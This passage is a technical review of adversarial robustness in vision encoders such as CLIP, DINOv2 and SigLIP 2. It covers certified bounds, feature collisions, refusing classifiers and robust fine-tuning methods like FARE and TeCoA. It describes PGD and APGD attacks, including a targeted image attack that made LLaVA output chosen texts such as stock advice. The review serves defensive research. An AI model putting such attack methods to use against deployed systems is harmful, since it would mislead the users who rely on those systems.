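Once the whole encoder is fine-tuned, its original score no longer predicts its robustness well. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10 raised its score from 0.98 to 8.93 and cut robust accuracy from 42.2 to 3.9 percent, though clean accuracy rose to 94.2 percent. But fine-tuning the ImageNet encoder on the clothing images raised robust accuracy from 0 to 63.5 percent.

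### Why a measured score is too low

Nern and colleagues searched for the worst allowed perturbation with 20 steps of PGD, which can miss it, so the measured score is a lower bound on the true one. A high score proves that the features can move a long way, but a low score may only mean that the attack was weak.

Testing with only one attack can make an encoder look much more robust than it is. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) attacked a protected CLIP encoder with an L2 budget of 8 and counted the images whose attacked features kept a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the clean ones. The share was 79.8 percent under PGD but only 5.4 percent under APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

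Guaranteeing stability requires an upper limit on how far any allowed perturbation can move the features, including perturbations no attack has found. An encoder for which such a limit has been proven is called a certified encoder.

### Guarantees from the encoder's provider

Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, consider a company that keeps its encoder on a server and sends customers only the features of their images. A customer knows the head but not the encoder, so neither side alone can work out how large a perturbation the whole classifier can withstand. Their solution splits the calculation:

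1. The customer calculates a radius R_F in feature space within which the head's prediction can't change. For a linear head, this could be the margin divided by the length of the weight difference.
2. The customer sends the image and R_F to the provider.
3. The provider tries a radius r for the image and uses CROWN, an existing method, to calculate a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ on the change in each feature i. The displacement is then at most √(Σᵢ max(lᵢ², uᵢ²)).
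4. If this is less than R_F, the provider tries a larger r, and otherwise a smaller one. The provider returns the largest r that passed.

In the two-dimensional example, R_F was 0.4. Suppose perturbations smaller than r change the first feature by between −0.1 and 0.2 and the second by between −0.3 and 0.1. The displacement is then at most √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36, which is less than R_F, so no perturbation smaller than r can change the label.

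Qu and colleagues also train encoders for which these limits are tighter. They add a penalty to the training loss equal to the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which limits how far the features can move. With encoders trained on small ImageNet pictures and heads that recognize house numbers, the average certified L2 radius was 0.009 after ordinary contrastive training, 0.015 after adversarial contrastive training and 0.258 with the penalty.

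The low figure for the adversarially trained encoder means only that this method can't rule out attacks beyond a radius of 0.015; such attacks may still fail. Even a radius of 0.258 is small, equal to a change of about 1.2 steps out of 255 if spread evenly over a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The encoder was also tiny, with four convolutional layers and 256 output features. The amount of computation grows with the cube of a layer's width, which makes the method hard to apply to a model the size of SigLIP 2.

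### Guarantees from averaging over noise

Xia and colleagues obtain guarantees for large encoders by adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, encoding each copy and averaging the features. If an attack is small compared with the noise, noisy copies of the clean image are hard to tell apart statistically from noisy copies of the attacked one, so their average features can't differ much.

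Let s be the average cosine similarity between the features of the clean image and those of its noisy copies, and let ĝ be the averaged encoder. For any perturbation with an L2 size of at most ε,

cos(ĝ(x + δ), g(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that the right side is positive. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If s is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the guaranteed similarity is 0.75 for a budget of 0.25 and 0.48 for a budget of 0.5.

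Ordinary encoders react too strongly to noise for this to work well, so Xia and colleagues put a small trained denoiser in front of the frozen encoder and a second network behind it to correct the features. With σ = 0.5 and a budget of 0.25, the share of images with a guaranteed similarity above 0.5 rose from 2.6 to 94.3 percent for CLIP and from 5.6 to 98.1 percent for SigLIP 2. With a budget of 0.5, only 37.2 and 56.4 percent had this guarantee, although APGD found no failures for either encoder. Even a budget of 0.5 is very small. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each color value by about a third of a step out of 255. Estimating s took 10,000 noisy copies per image.

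A similarity above 0.5 often isn't enough to protect a label. Xia and colleagues derive the similarity that would be. If a zero-shot classifier's top class leads a rival by a margin m and the two text vectors have a cosine similarity of r, the attacked features must keep a similarity to the clean ones above

√(1 − m² / (2(1 − r))).

In the earlier CLIP example, m was 0.05 and r was 0.8, so the required similarity is 0.997. The guarantee could protect that label only if noise alone hardly changed the features. A wider margin requires less similarity.

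### Robust features from the geometry of the data

Garg and colleagues start from the images instead of an encoder. They treat each image as a point in a graph and connect two points if their distance is at most T. They then give each image a number vᵢ that minimises

Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all connected pairs,

subject to the numbers averaging 0 and their squares adding up to 1. The first part favours stability, since nearby images should get similar values, and the conditions prevent all images from getting the same value. The solution is the second eigenvector of a matrix called the graph's Laplacian. Further eigenvectors give further features.

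For example, suppose the images form two clusters. Images in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, images in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and T is 6ε. The graph then has two separate parts, and the feature takes one value on each. If an attacker moves every image by ε, distances within a cluster grow to at most 6ε and distances between clusters shrink to at least 8ε. The clusters stay unconnected, so the feature doesn't change.

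In general, the combined change in the feature over all images, apart from a possible swap of signs, is at most

2√2 · √((λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻)).

Here λ₂ and λ₃ are the second- and third-smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian. The plus and minus signs refer to graphs with thresholds T + 2ε and T − 2ε. The threshold shifts by 2ε because moving two images by ε each changes the distance between them by at most 2ε. The bound is small if λ₂ hardly changes with the threshold and is well separated from λ₃.

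Garg and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If any robust feature exists for a dataset, their method finds one that is robust to a sixth of the budget, though it is less stable by an amount that depends on the graph. In favourable cases, then, if their method fails, no encoder could have a very robust feature on those images. They consider this result mainly theoretical, because in many practical settings a meaningful bound would require an extremely large dataset.

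The method ignores labels, so nothing guarantees that its features are useful. They were useful on handwritten digits, where a linear classifier using 20 of them did better under large perturbations than a small adversarially trained network. But the attacks were built against that network and then transferred to the classifier, which gave the new features an advantage. In a separate test with 45 pairs of digits, the bound had a correlation of 0.52 with the error rates of adversarially trained networks under attack, after one outlier was removed.

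### What robustly trained features look like

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared the features of ordinary ResNet-50 networks with those of ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3. It repeated Sabour and colleagues' guide-image attack, which changes a starting photograph to make its features match those of a target photograph, but with practically no limit on the size of the change.

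With the ordinary encoder, the result still looked much like the starting photograph, but with the adversarially trained one it looked like the target. This held even when the search started from random noise or the target came from a class the network had never seen. Engstrom and colleagues call such features approximately invertible because one can recover an image's main content from them, though not every detail.

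They then limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. The ordinary encoder's features came close to the target's after small changes, but the adversarially trained encoder's features did so only when the limit was much larger than the one used in training. Robust training therefore seems to make near-collisions hard to produce, even with perturbations well beyond the size used in training.

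Individual features also became easier to interpret. When Engstrom and colleagues changed an image to increase one feature of the robust encoder, the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, appeared whatever the starting image. With the ordinary encoder, the results mostly looked meaningless.

Later work supports the finding on invertibility. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started from a grey image and searched for one with the same CLIP features as a photograph. The search produced pictures with the right content when it used an adversarially trained CLIP encoder, but only noise when it used the ordinary one. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) repeated the inversion and recovered clear object shapes for images the network could learn, but not for the others.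 Inversion quality therefore varies between images, even within one network.

An ordinary encoder may retain a picture's content even when inversion fails. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) reconstructs images from features using a diffusion model, which supplies information about what natural images look like. With this help, encoders trained without labels were easier to invert than those trained with labels. Unlike ordinary encoders, robust encoders can be inverted without this help by a plain search for an image with matching features, probably because tiny, meaningless changes to the image are no longer enough to produce a match.

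Adversarial training can also make features less useful. Engstrom and colleagues' robust network reached 57.9 percent accuracy on clean ImageNet images, compared with 76.1 percent for the ordinary one. Under attack, the robust network's accuracy was 35.2 percent and the ordinary one's was 0.1 percent. But the effect on clean images depends on the task. Croce and colleagues tested whether encoders agree with people about which of two pictures is more similar to a third. Adversarial training raised a small CLIP encoder's agreement from 85.1 to 91.1 percent on clean images, and from 0 to 71.8 percent under attacks with a budget of 4/255.

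## Is a robust encoder necessary, and is it enough?

No head can be reliable if an attacker can give images of different classes the same features. But features can move far without harm if the head ignores the directions in which they move. And an encoder whose features hardly move can still lead to wrong answers.

A trustworthy system should label images correctly under attack, have confidence that matches how often it is right, and reject unfamiliar images without rejecting ordinary ones. The attacks by Inkawhich and colleagues showed that all three depend on the network's internal features.

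### Collisions defeat every head

Suppose an attacker can cause a collision by altering a panda photograph u and a gibbon photograph v, each within the budget, so that the encoder outputs the same features z for both. A deterministic head assigns z a single label, so it misclassifies at least one of the images.

Having the head output probabilities doesn't help. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues proved this for classifiers that receive the images directly in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021), and the same steps work for features. Let q_u be the lowest probability the head gives to the correct class of u under any allowed perturbation, and define q_v the same way.

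1. At z, the head gives "panda" some probability p and "gibbon" 1 − p.
2. Since q_u and q_v are the lowest values, q_u is at most p and q_v is at most 1 − p.
3. Therefore q_u + q_v ≤ 1.

If the head does equally well on both images, it can't guarantee either more than a 50 percent chance of a correct label. It could avoid a wrong label by rejecting the features z, but only if no ordinary image has them. If the altered panda has the same features as an unaltered photograph of a gibbon, the head can't reject one without rejecting the other.

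Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, use such pairs to derive a lower bound on the loss of any head. They draw a graph that connects each image to every image of the other class with which it can collide. The fewest errors a deterministic head can make equals the largest number of colliding pairs that can be chosen so that no two share an image. If one panda can collide with two gibbons, for example, the best head misclassifies the panda and gets both gibbons right. A head that outputs probabilities achieves its lowest average loss, 0.64, by assigning "gibbon" a probability of two-thirds at both collisions, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50 percent.

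The bound applies to any head, however large, because it depends only on the encoder, the images and the budget. A search that misses some collisions can only make the bound too low.

### What makes collisions easier

Without an encoder, an attacker can make two images u and v identical by moving each one halfway towards the other, which takes an L2 budget of ½‖u − v‖. An encoder can reduce the budget needed to make their features identical, but can't increase it. If the encoder is linear, the attacker only has to remove the part of the difference that affects the features. For example, if two images differ by (6, 8) and the encoder uses only the first number, the required budget falls from 5 to 3.

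Setting negative results to zero also helps the attacker. Bhagoji and colleagues give the example of u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5), with an encoder that only replaces negative numbers with zero. Moving u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5), a distance of 5 each, gives both inputs the features (4, 0). Making the inputs identical would require moving each by 6.02.

They then calculated the bound layer by layer for small networks that separate two classes of handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The networks had layers of 300, 200 and 2 units, and the L2 budgets ranged from 2 to 6. The bound rose at the first linear layer, which reduces 784 pixels to 300 numbers, then rose considerably when the network set negative results to zero. The second linear layer added little. Networks with layers half or a quarter as wide had higher bounds. A linear convolutional layer, which outputs more numbers than it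 receives, didn't raise the bound.

Adversarial training lowered the bound, so it reduces collisions. But each increase in the training budget helped less than the last, and some layers trained with a larger budget were less robust than the same layers trained with a smaller one. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried to find collisions with a version of APGD, which did far worse than their own algorithm. So if a gradient attack finds no collisions, that is only weak evidence that there are none. Their algorithm is too slow for ImageNet encoders and can't handle attention, so it can't be used on DINOv2 or SigLIP 2.

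Collisions make errors unavoidable only when they are between images of different classes, within the budget. *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that collisions are inevitable if a network's first layer outputs fewer numbers than it receives. With 784 inputs and 300 outputs, an image can change in at least 484 independent directions without affecting any feature, and no later layer can recover the difference. ResNet-18 also has to give many images the same 512 features, and ideally it would do so for two photographs of the same panda that differ by a blade of grass.

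### Avoiding collisions is a weak requirement

An encoder can avoid every collision and still be easy to attack. Wang and Cullina (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* that by the collision test, any encoder that gives different images different features is perfectly robust, because later layers could in theory undo whatever it did. By this test, then, only the layers that reduce the number of dimensions contribute to vulnerability. Most intermediate layers of convolutional networks output more numbers than the image contains. ResNet-18's first layer, for example, turns 150,528 numbers into 802,816. The same problem could arise with vision-language models, because 256 patch vectors from a large CLIP encoder contain 262,144 numbers.

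When an attack brings the features of two different images close together, a head may need extremely large weights to tell them apart. Suppose attacks can bring a panda and a gibbon to features only 0.01 apart. For a linear head to label both correctly, with a margin of at least 1 each, the difference between its panda and gibbon weight vectors must have length at least 200. That length was 0.63 in the earlier CLIP example. So for any head with weights of ordinary size, nearly identical features are almost as harmful as identical ones.

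Wang and Cullina solve this by multiplying the features by a random matrix that reduces them to fewer numbers, and only then looking for collisions. An encoder does well on this version of the test if images of different classes stay apart even after this random mixing.

### Features can move far without doing harm

Suppose an encoder outputs two features. The first is 1 for pandas and −1 for gibbons, and an attack can shift it by at most 0.1. The second is 2 for pandas and −2 for gibbons, but an attack can shift it by up to 100. The head predicts "panda" if its score is positive.

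| Head's weights | Score of a clean panda | Lowest score under attack | Worst-case label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | panda |
| (1, 0.005) | 1.01 | 0.41 | panda |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −97.1 | gibbon |

The encoder has an adversarial sensitivity score of about 100, which is very large compared with the distance between the classes, yet the first head is never wrong. The theorem of Nern and colleagues guarantees this head's label only when the features move by at most 1, so it can't guarantee the label here. The theorem allows for movement in the worst direction, but these features can move far in only one direction, and movement in that direction doesn't affect the head's output.

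This encoder has no collisions between pandas and gibbons because the first feature always separates them. But a random matrix might reduce the two features to a single number, 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. A clean panda then gets 2.2 and a clean gibbon gets −2.2, but an attack can shift either by about 80, so the classes collide easily. Wang and Cullina's version of the test therefore detects an unstable feature that the original test misses.

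### Can a head find the stable directions?

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, tried to build such heads for real networks without retraining the encoder. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the encoder and calculate the matrix of average products between features.
2. Find the matrix's eigenvectors uᵢ, which are directions at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the features of ordinary images vary along uᵢ.
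3. For each class c with weights w_c, give each direction the score λᵢ(w_c · uᵢ)².
4. Keep the K directions with the highest scores for each class, and remove all other directions from the head's weights.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255. Singh and colleagues built the attacks against the modified networks. The last two networks used different forms of adversarial training. TRADES, one such form, balances clean accuracy against stable predictions.

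| Training | Clean accuracy, original head | Clean accuracy, restricted head | Robust accuracy, original head | Robust accuracy, restricted head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.3% | 88.5% | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| adversarial, PGD | 83.5% | 83.2% | 42.2% | 43.3% |
| adversarial, TRADES | 81.2% | 80.7% | 51.9% | 53.5% |

Restricting the head helped every network, as the two-feature example would suggest. But it raised the ordinary network's robust accuracy by only 3 points, while training the whole network with PGD raised it by 41. If the ordinary encoder has directions that are both stable and useful, this method didn't find them.

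This method might not be the best one, because its score doesn't measure how far an attack can move the features in each direction. The score is high for directions in which ordinary images vary a lot and on which the head relies heavily. The theorem behind the method assumes a single limit on the encoder's sensitivity in all directions. A head trained on attacked images could in principle do better.

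Other evidence suggests that the later layers can't make a network robust on their own. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* reports that retraining only the high-level layers wasn't enough. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* finds that every layer of an adversarially trained network contributes to its robustness, but the earlier ones contribute more.

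Robust and fragile features may also be hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* gives the example of a robust feature that responds to the shape of a whole dog. One of its components may be a fragile feature that responds to the texture of the dog's nose, and other components could predict "dog" equally well. A head that discards every fragile feature might then lose part of what the robust feature depends on.

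### Heads that can refuse to answer

Rejecting suspicious images is another way to cope with large displacements. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move an image's features any distance, but only along a random line.

This attacker can fool any classifier that must always give a label, however well the encoder separates the classes. In a huge ball in feature space, centred near the data, at least one class must occupy no more than half the volume. If an image belongs to that class, a random point in the ball has at least an even chance of getting a different label, so the attacker succeeds along about half of all random directions, or more. Changing the decision boundary to protect one class makes another easier to attack.

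A classifier that can refuse to answer does much better. It finds the training image with the nearest features and uses its label if the distance is less than a threshold τ. Otherwise it answers "don't know". To cause an error, the attacker's line must pass within τ of a training image from another class. If there are m training images, the features have n dimensions and the nearest image of another class is at distance r, the probability of this is at most

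m (τ/r)ⁿ⁻¹,

provided that τ is small compared with r. With 50,000 training images and τ equal to half of r, the formula guarantees nothing in 10 dimensions, where it gives 98. In 512 dimensions, the probability is practically zero.

Balcan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 512 features from a ResNet-18. They had trained the network with labels to give images of the same class similar features. A linear head misclassified 5.6 percent of clean images and all of the attacked ones. The best version of the refusing classifier, which also discarded training images too close to another class, had an error rate of 4.1 percent on clean images and 4.8 percent under attack. It gave no answer for 3.3 percent of clean images.

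These attacks moved the features directly instead of changing pixels, so the results don't show how the classifier would do against PGD. A real attacker can often choose the direction in which the features move. For instance, Sabour and colleagues' guide-image attack moved features very close to those of a real image from another class, where a nearest-neighbour rule would accept them. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that no classifier can withstand an attacker who can move the features any distance in any direction. Refusal therefore still depends on the encoder to keep the features of attacked images away from those of other classes.

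It also doesn't prevent attacks designed to make the classifier reject an image. In this experiment, a refusal counts as a success for the defence, but a pet-breed classifier makes a mistake when it rejects a clear photograph of a dog. For the classifier to keep accepting attacked images, their features must stay within τ of those of a training image of the right class. Rejecting only the right images therefore probably requires more stable features than labelling images correctly does. A head can separate pandas from gibbons with one feature, but a detector usually needs many, because unfamiliar images can differ from familiar ones in many ways.

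### When small displacement becomes necessary

The provider of a general-purpose encoder can't choose which directions each customer's head uses, as the builder of a single system can. In the two-feature example, the second feature, which an attack can change almost at will, might measure how striped an animal is. The panda classifier doesn't need it, but another customer's classifier for tabby cats might. Customers may also have too few images to find out which directions are stable, because a pretrained encoder helps most when training data is scarce, as Nern and colleagues note.

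Small feature displacement can be strictly necessary for an encoder's provider. Suppose the encoder has to be safe for every linear head whose decision boundary is at least a distance r from an image's clean features. The theorem of Nern and colleagues implies that a displacement below r is enough. But if an allowed perturbation moves the features by more than r, some head will fail, because the attack will cross a boundary placed at distance r from the clean features and at right angles to the movement.

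Some of these heads would serve no useful purpose, so a provider who knew every customer's task could limit the displacement in only some directions. But when anyone can download an encoder and use it for anything, keeping the displacement small in every direction is the only protection that doesn't depend on the customer.

Trustworthy prediction therefore requires a robust encoder when the encoder is shared, but not strictly when it serves a single system. A single system needs only an encoder that avoids collisions between classes and a head that uses the features well. However, the results of Singh and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't produce an encoder for which such a head is easy to find.

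In this argument, the encoder is everything that turns pixels into features, including any denoiser placed in front of the network. A denoiser could prevent collisions that a fragile network alone would allow.

### Why stability isn't enough

A robust encoder doesn't protect every possible head, because a head with very large weights can undo the encoder's benefits. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) derives a condition under which robustness in one part of a network carries over to the later layers. The condition requires a sufficiently strong dependency between that part and each layer after it.

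An encoder can also be stable when it should respond. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, found that very different images can have the same features and so get the same label, because layers that set negative results to zero discard how negative they were. Ozbulak and colleagues show that weights can cause this too, whatever non-linear rule the network uses. In both cases the displacement is zero or close to it, which is desirable for irrelevant changes but means the encoder can miss a change from a panda to a gibbon. Jacobsen and colleagues' classifier had this weakness, giving pictures of two different things exactly the same scores.

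Training for more stability can make this worse if the budget includes changes that matter. Suppose a photograph contains a distant price tag reading 3.99, and the decimal point is three black pixels on a white background. Erasing the point changes nine colour values by 1 each, which is an L2 change of 3. An encoder that is highly stable at this budget must give 3.99 and 399 nearly the same features, so a head with ordinary weights will misread one of them. The encoder would still score well on stability, and its clean accuracy might not reveal the problem if few test images depend on such small details.

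Stability at one budget is also weak evidence of stability at larger ones. Singh and colleagues attacked the PGD-trained network from the table above at several L-infinity budgets. Its accuracy was 64.0 percent at 4/255 and 42.2 percent at 8/255, the budget used in training, but only 23.3 percent at 12/255 and 11.7 percent at 16/255. Restricting the head raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point at each of the two largest budgets. Changes that a norm measures badly, such as shifting the picture sideways by one pixel, may lie outside every budget tested.

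Finally, the encoder can be wrong without any attack. The TRADES network, the most robust in the table, mislabels 19 percent of unmodified CIFAR-10 images, while the ordinary network mislabels 5 percent. If a robust encoder gives an unmodified image of a panda the features of a gibbon, it will also give gibbon features to slightly changed versions of that image.

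## How are robust encoders trained, and how well do they hold?

Almost all robust encoders come from adversarial training. For CLIP, researchers usually train the released image encoder a little further on attacked images. The new encoder withstands many small attacks that completely defeat the original. However, it is less accurate on ordinary images, and its protection fades quickly when attacks are larger than those used in training.

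### Training against an attack

Adversarial training puts one optimisation problem inside another. With θ for the network's weights, it is

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ).

The inner problem is an attack in which the weights stay fixed while PGD searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most on each image. In the outer problem, a gradient step changes the weights to lower the loss while those perturbations stay fixed. The next batch needs new attacks because the old ones were computed for weights that have since changed. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbations fixed in the outer step if the attack found the true worst case, but PGD may not find it.

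A ten-step attack takes ten forward and backward passes through the network, and the weight update takes one more. Each image therefore requires about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

The earlier example with two measurements, one strong but noisy and one faint but more reliable, shows why adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. After ordinary training, the classifier labels 98.7 percent of clean images correctly, but an attacker who can shift both measurements by 0.2 reduces this to 7.6 percent. Under attack, the faint measurement points to the wrong class on average, so adversarial training lowers its weight to zero. This raises accuracy on attacked images to 78.8 percent but lowers accuracy on clean images to 84.1 percent, because the classifier no longer uses the measurement that is more reliable on clean images.

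Some earlier work also changed the network's design. In 2019, Xie and colleagues gave an ImageNet classifier denoising layers that average each feature with similar features elsewhere in the picture. The layers and the rest of the classifier were trained together on adversarial examples, whereas Liao and colleagues had used a separate denoiser. The CLIP methods described below also use adversarial training but don't change the encoder's design.

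### Training with labels: TeCoA

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, in 2023. It treats CLIP as a zero-shot classifier for ImageNet and trains the image encoder to label attacked images correctly. Let t_k be the fixed text vector for "A photo of a <class k>" and s_k = cos(g(x + δ), t_k). The loss for an image of class y is

L_TeCoA = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp(s_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k) ).

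The attack lowers the image's agreement with its own label relative to the other labels, and training restores it.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with the loss. It involves only the text vectors of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort features that matter for anything else. It also ignores the length of the image's feature vector. If training tripled that length, every cosine similarity would stay the same, but a vision-language model that uses the features without normalizing them would receive very different input.

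### Training without labels: a FARE step

Schlarmann and colleagues propose FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) instead. Its loss uses no labels and no text. With g₀ for the original encoder, whose weights never change, and g for the copy in training, it is

L_FARE = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖².

One training step works as follows.

1. Run a batch of unlabelled images through g₀ and store the clean features.
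2. Add a small random perturbation to each image. Like other untargeted feature attacks, this one needs a random start, because g and g₀ are identical at first.
3. Run ten rounds of PGD on g to move each image's features as far as possible from the stored ones.
4. Hold the attacked images fixed and adjust the weights of g to bring their features back towards the stored ones.

Suppose g₀ gives the clean panda features (2, −1), and the attack moves the output of g to (−1, 3). The loss is the squared distance between them, 3² + 4² = 25. If the weight update moves the output for the same attacked image to (−0.4, 2.2), the loss falls to 16. The target stays at (2, −1). An encoder that gave every image the same features would have a high loss, because the stored features differ from image to image.

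TeCoA and FARE train encoders on different kinds of attack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) compared the two attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images. FARE's attack moved an image's features further from the clean ones, leaving an average cosine similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.60 after TeCoA's. But TeCoA's attack moved the features further from the label's text, reducing that similarity from 0.285 to 0.120, compared with 0.170 after FARE's. An encoder trained with TeCoA therefore learns to resist movement away from labels, while one trained with FARE learns to resist movement in any direction.

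### Why FARE's encoder can replace the original

Let r be the largest distance between g₀(x) and the new encoder's features for any allowed version of the image. The unaltered image is an allowed version, so the new encoder's clean features lie within r of the original's. By the triangle inequality, no allowed attack can move the new encoder's features by more than 2r. Lowering the FARE loss therefore limits both the adversarial sensitivity score and the change in clean features.

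A linear head trained on the original encoder gives every allowed version of the image the label it gave the clean image before the encoder swap, as long as its decision boundary is more than r from g₀(x). But PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so the true r may be larger than the estimate.

For zero-shot classification, Schlarmann and colleagues proved that an image's cosine similarity to any text changes by at most

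(2 / ‖g₀(x)‖) · ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖.

If the original features have length 10 and fine-tuning moves them by 0.5, their similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1, even when the text describes a class that didn't appear in training. A change of that size could still flip a label with a margin of 0.05.

Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with a robust one, leaving the projector and language model unchanged. They then attacked the complete model, including the new encoder, using the correct captions and answers as labels. If an image resisted the first rounds, they attacked it again at higher numerical precision.

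| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Captions (CIDEr), clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |

FARE kept much more of the original encoder's performance on clean inputs than TeCoA did, and resisted attacks about as well. But even the better FARE encoder, though far more robust than the original, lost about 60 percent of its caption score under attack.

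The protection was much stronger when the attacker needed one exact sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen texts, such as advice to sell one's stocks, using 25 images for each text. They ran the attack for 10,000 steps because it succeeded much less often with 500. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded every time at 2/255. With either encoder trained at 4/255, it never succeeded, even when the attack's perturbations were also 4/255.

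Schlarmann and colleagues trained their encoder with only two passes through ImageNet, which they estimate took about 0.2 percent of the compute used to train the original CLIP.

### Holding clean features in place

FARE's clean accuracy can fall sharply early in training, especially with large budgets. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *LORE*, which sets an explicit limit on how far the clean features may move. It minimises the average FARE loss subject to

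‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ ‖g₀(x)‖².

With ρ = 0.1, the clean features may move by up to 32 percent of their original length. A small second network gives each image a weight λ(x), and the training loss becomes

‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖² + λ(x) · ( ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖² − ρ ‖g₀(x)‖² ).

After several updates to the encoder, one update to the second network raises λ(x) for images over the limit and lowers it for those under it. Adding a clean-feature penalty with the same weight for every image gave a worse trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

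LORE also works on DINOv2. Khodabandeh and colleagues trained the base-sized model with each method at 8/255, using a fixed ImageNet head, then attacked it with APGD. FARE reached 69.4 percent accuracy on clean images and 16.0 percent under attack at 8/255, while LORE reached 80.5 and 21.8 percent. But on a smaller DINOv2 trained and tested at 4/255, FARE was slightly more accurate under attack, at 30.7 percent to LORE's 30.3, although LORE was 8 points better on clean images.

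Khodabandeh and colleagues show that the limit keeps the change in any cosine similarity below 2√ρ, which is 0.63 for ρ = 0.1. This is still too loose to guarantee the good clean accuracy seen in experiments.

### Better texts for training

Waseda and colleagues brought text back by adding a caption term to FARE's loss, using richer text than ImageNet's class names. A vision-language model describes each training image in about 50 words. The attack moves the image's features away from both the original features and the caption, and training moves them back towards both. Removing adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered average robust accuracy by 1.5 points, so descriptions of colour, shape and texture seem to help.

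Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* that robust training should resemble CLIP's original training. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million images and texts from the web. It perturbs a whole batch at once so that images no longer match their own texts, then trains the encoder to restore the matches. Adding a loss term that limits how far the features move raised clean accuracy from 54.3 to 57.5 percent, with almost no effect on robustness. A different term, which limits changes in how well each image matches the batch's texts, raised robust accuracy from 34.9 to 37.4 percent but slightly lowered clean accuracy. The full method uses both terms.

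In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked pictures of six kinds of animal to make them less similar to "A photo of a ...". The attack succeeded every time, but only 64.8 percent of the attacked images also became less similar to detailed descriptions of the animal. Their fine-tuning method, SAFT, therefore attacks the average similarity to five descriptions written by a language model. To remove invented details, it keeps only the descriptions whose text vectors are closest to the class name's. This filtering raised average robust accuracy under PGD from 33.6 to 35.4 percent.

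### Which results can we compare?

The next table gives average zero-shot accuracy on datasets that the encoders weren't fine-tuned on. ViT-L/14 is the large CLIP transformer with 14-pixel patches, and the two ViT-B models are smaller. The attacks come from AutoAttack, but the first two groups use only its first two attacks. Each encoder's L-infinity budget was the same in training and testing.

| Setting | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
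|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, 4/255, 13 datasets | original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| same | TeCoA | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| same | FARE | 61.1% | 32.4% |
| ViT-B/32, 4/255, 13 datasets | original CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% |
| same | FARE | 44.7% | 18.2% |
| same | LORE | 50.2% | 22.5% |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255, 16 datasets | TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| same | FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| same | FARE with captions | 51.6% | 25.8% |
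| ViT-B/32, 1/255, 14 datasets | TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| same | FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| same | AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8% | 37.7% |
| ViT-B/32, 1/255, 15 datasets, trained on Tiny-ImageNet | TeCoA | 43.1% | 23.6% |
| same | SAFT | 55.3% | 30.1% |

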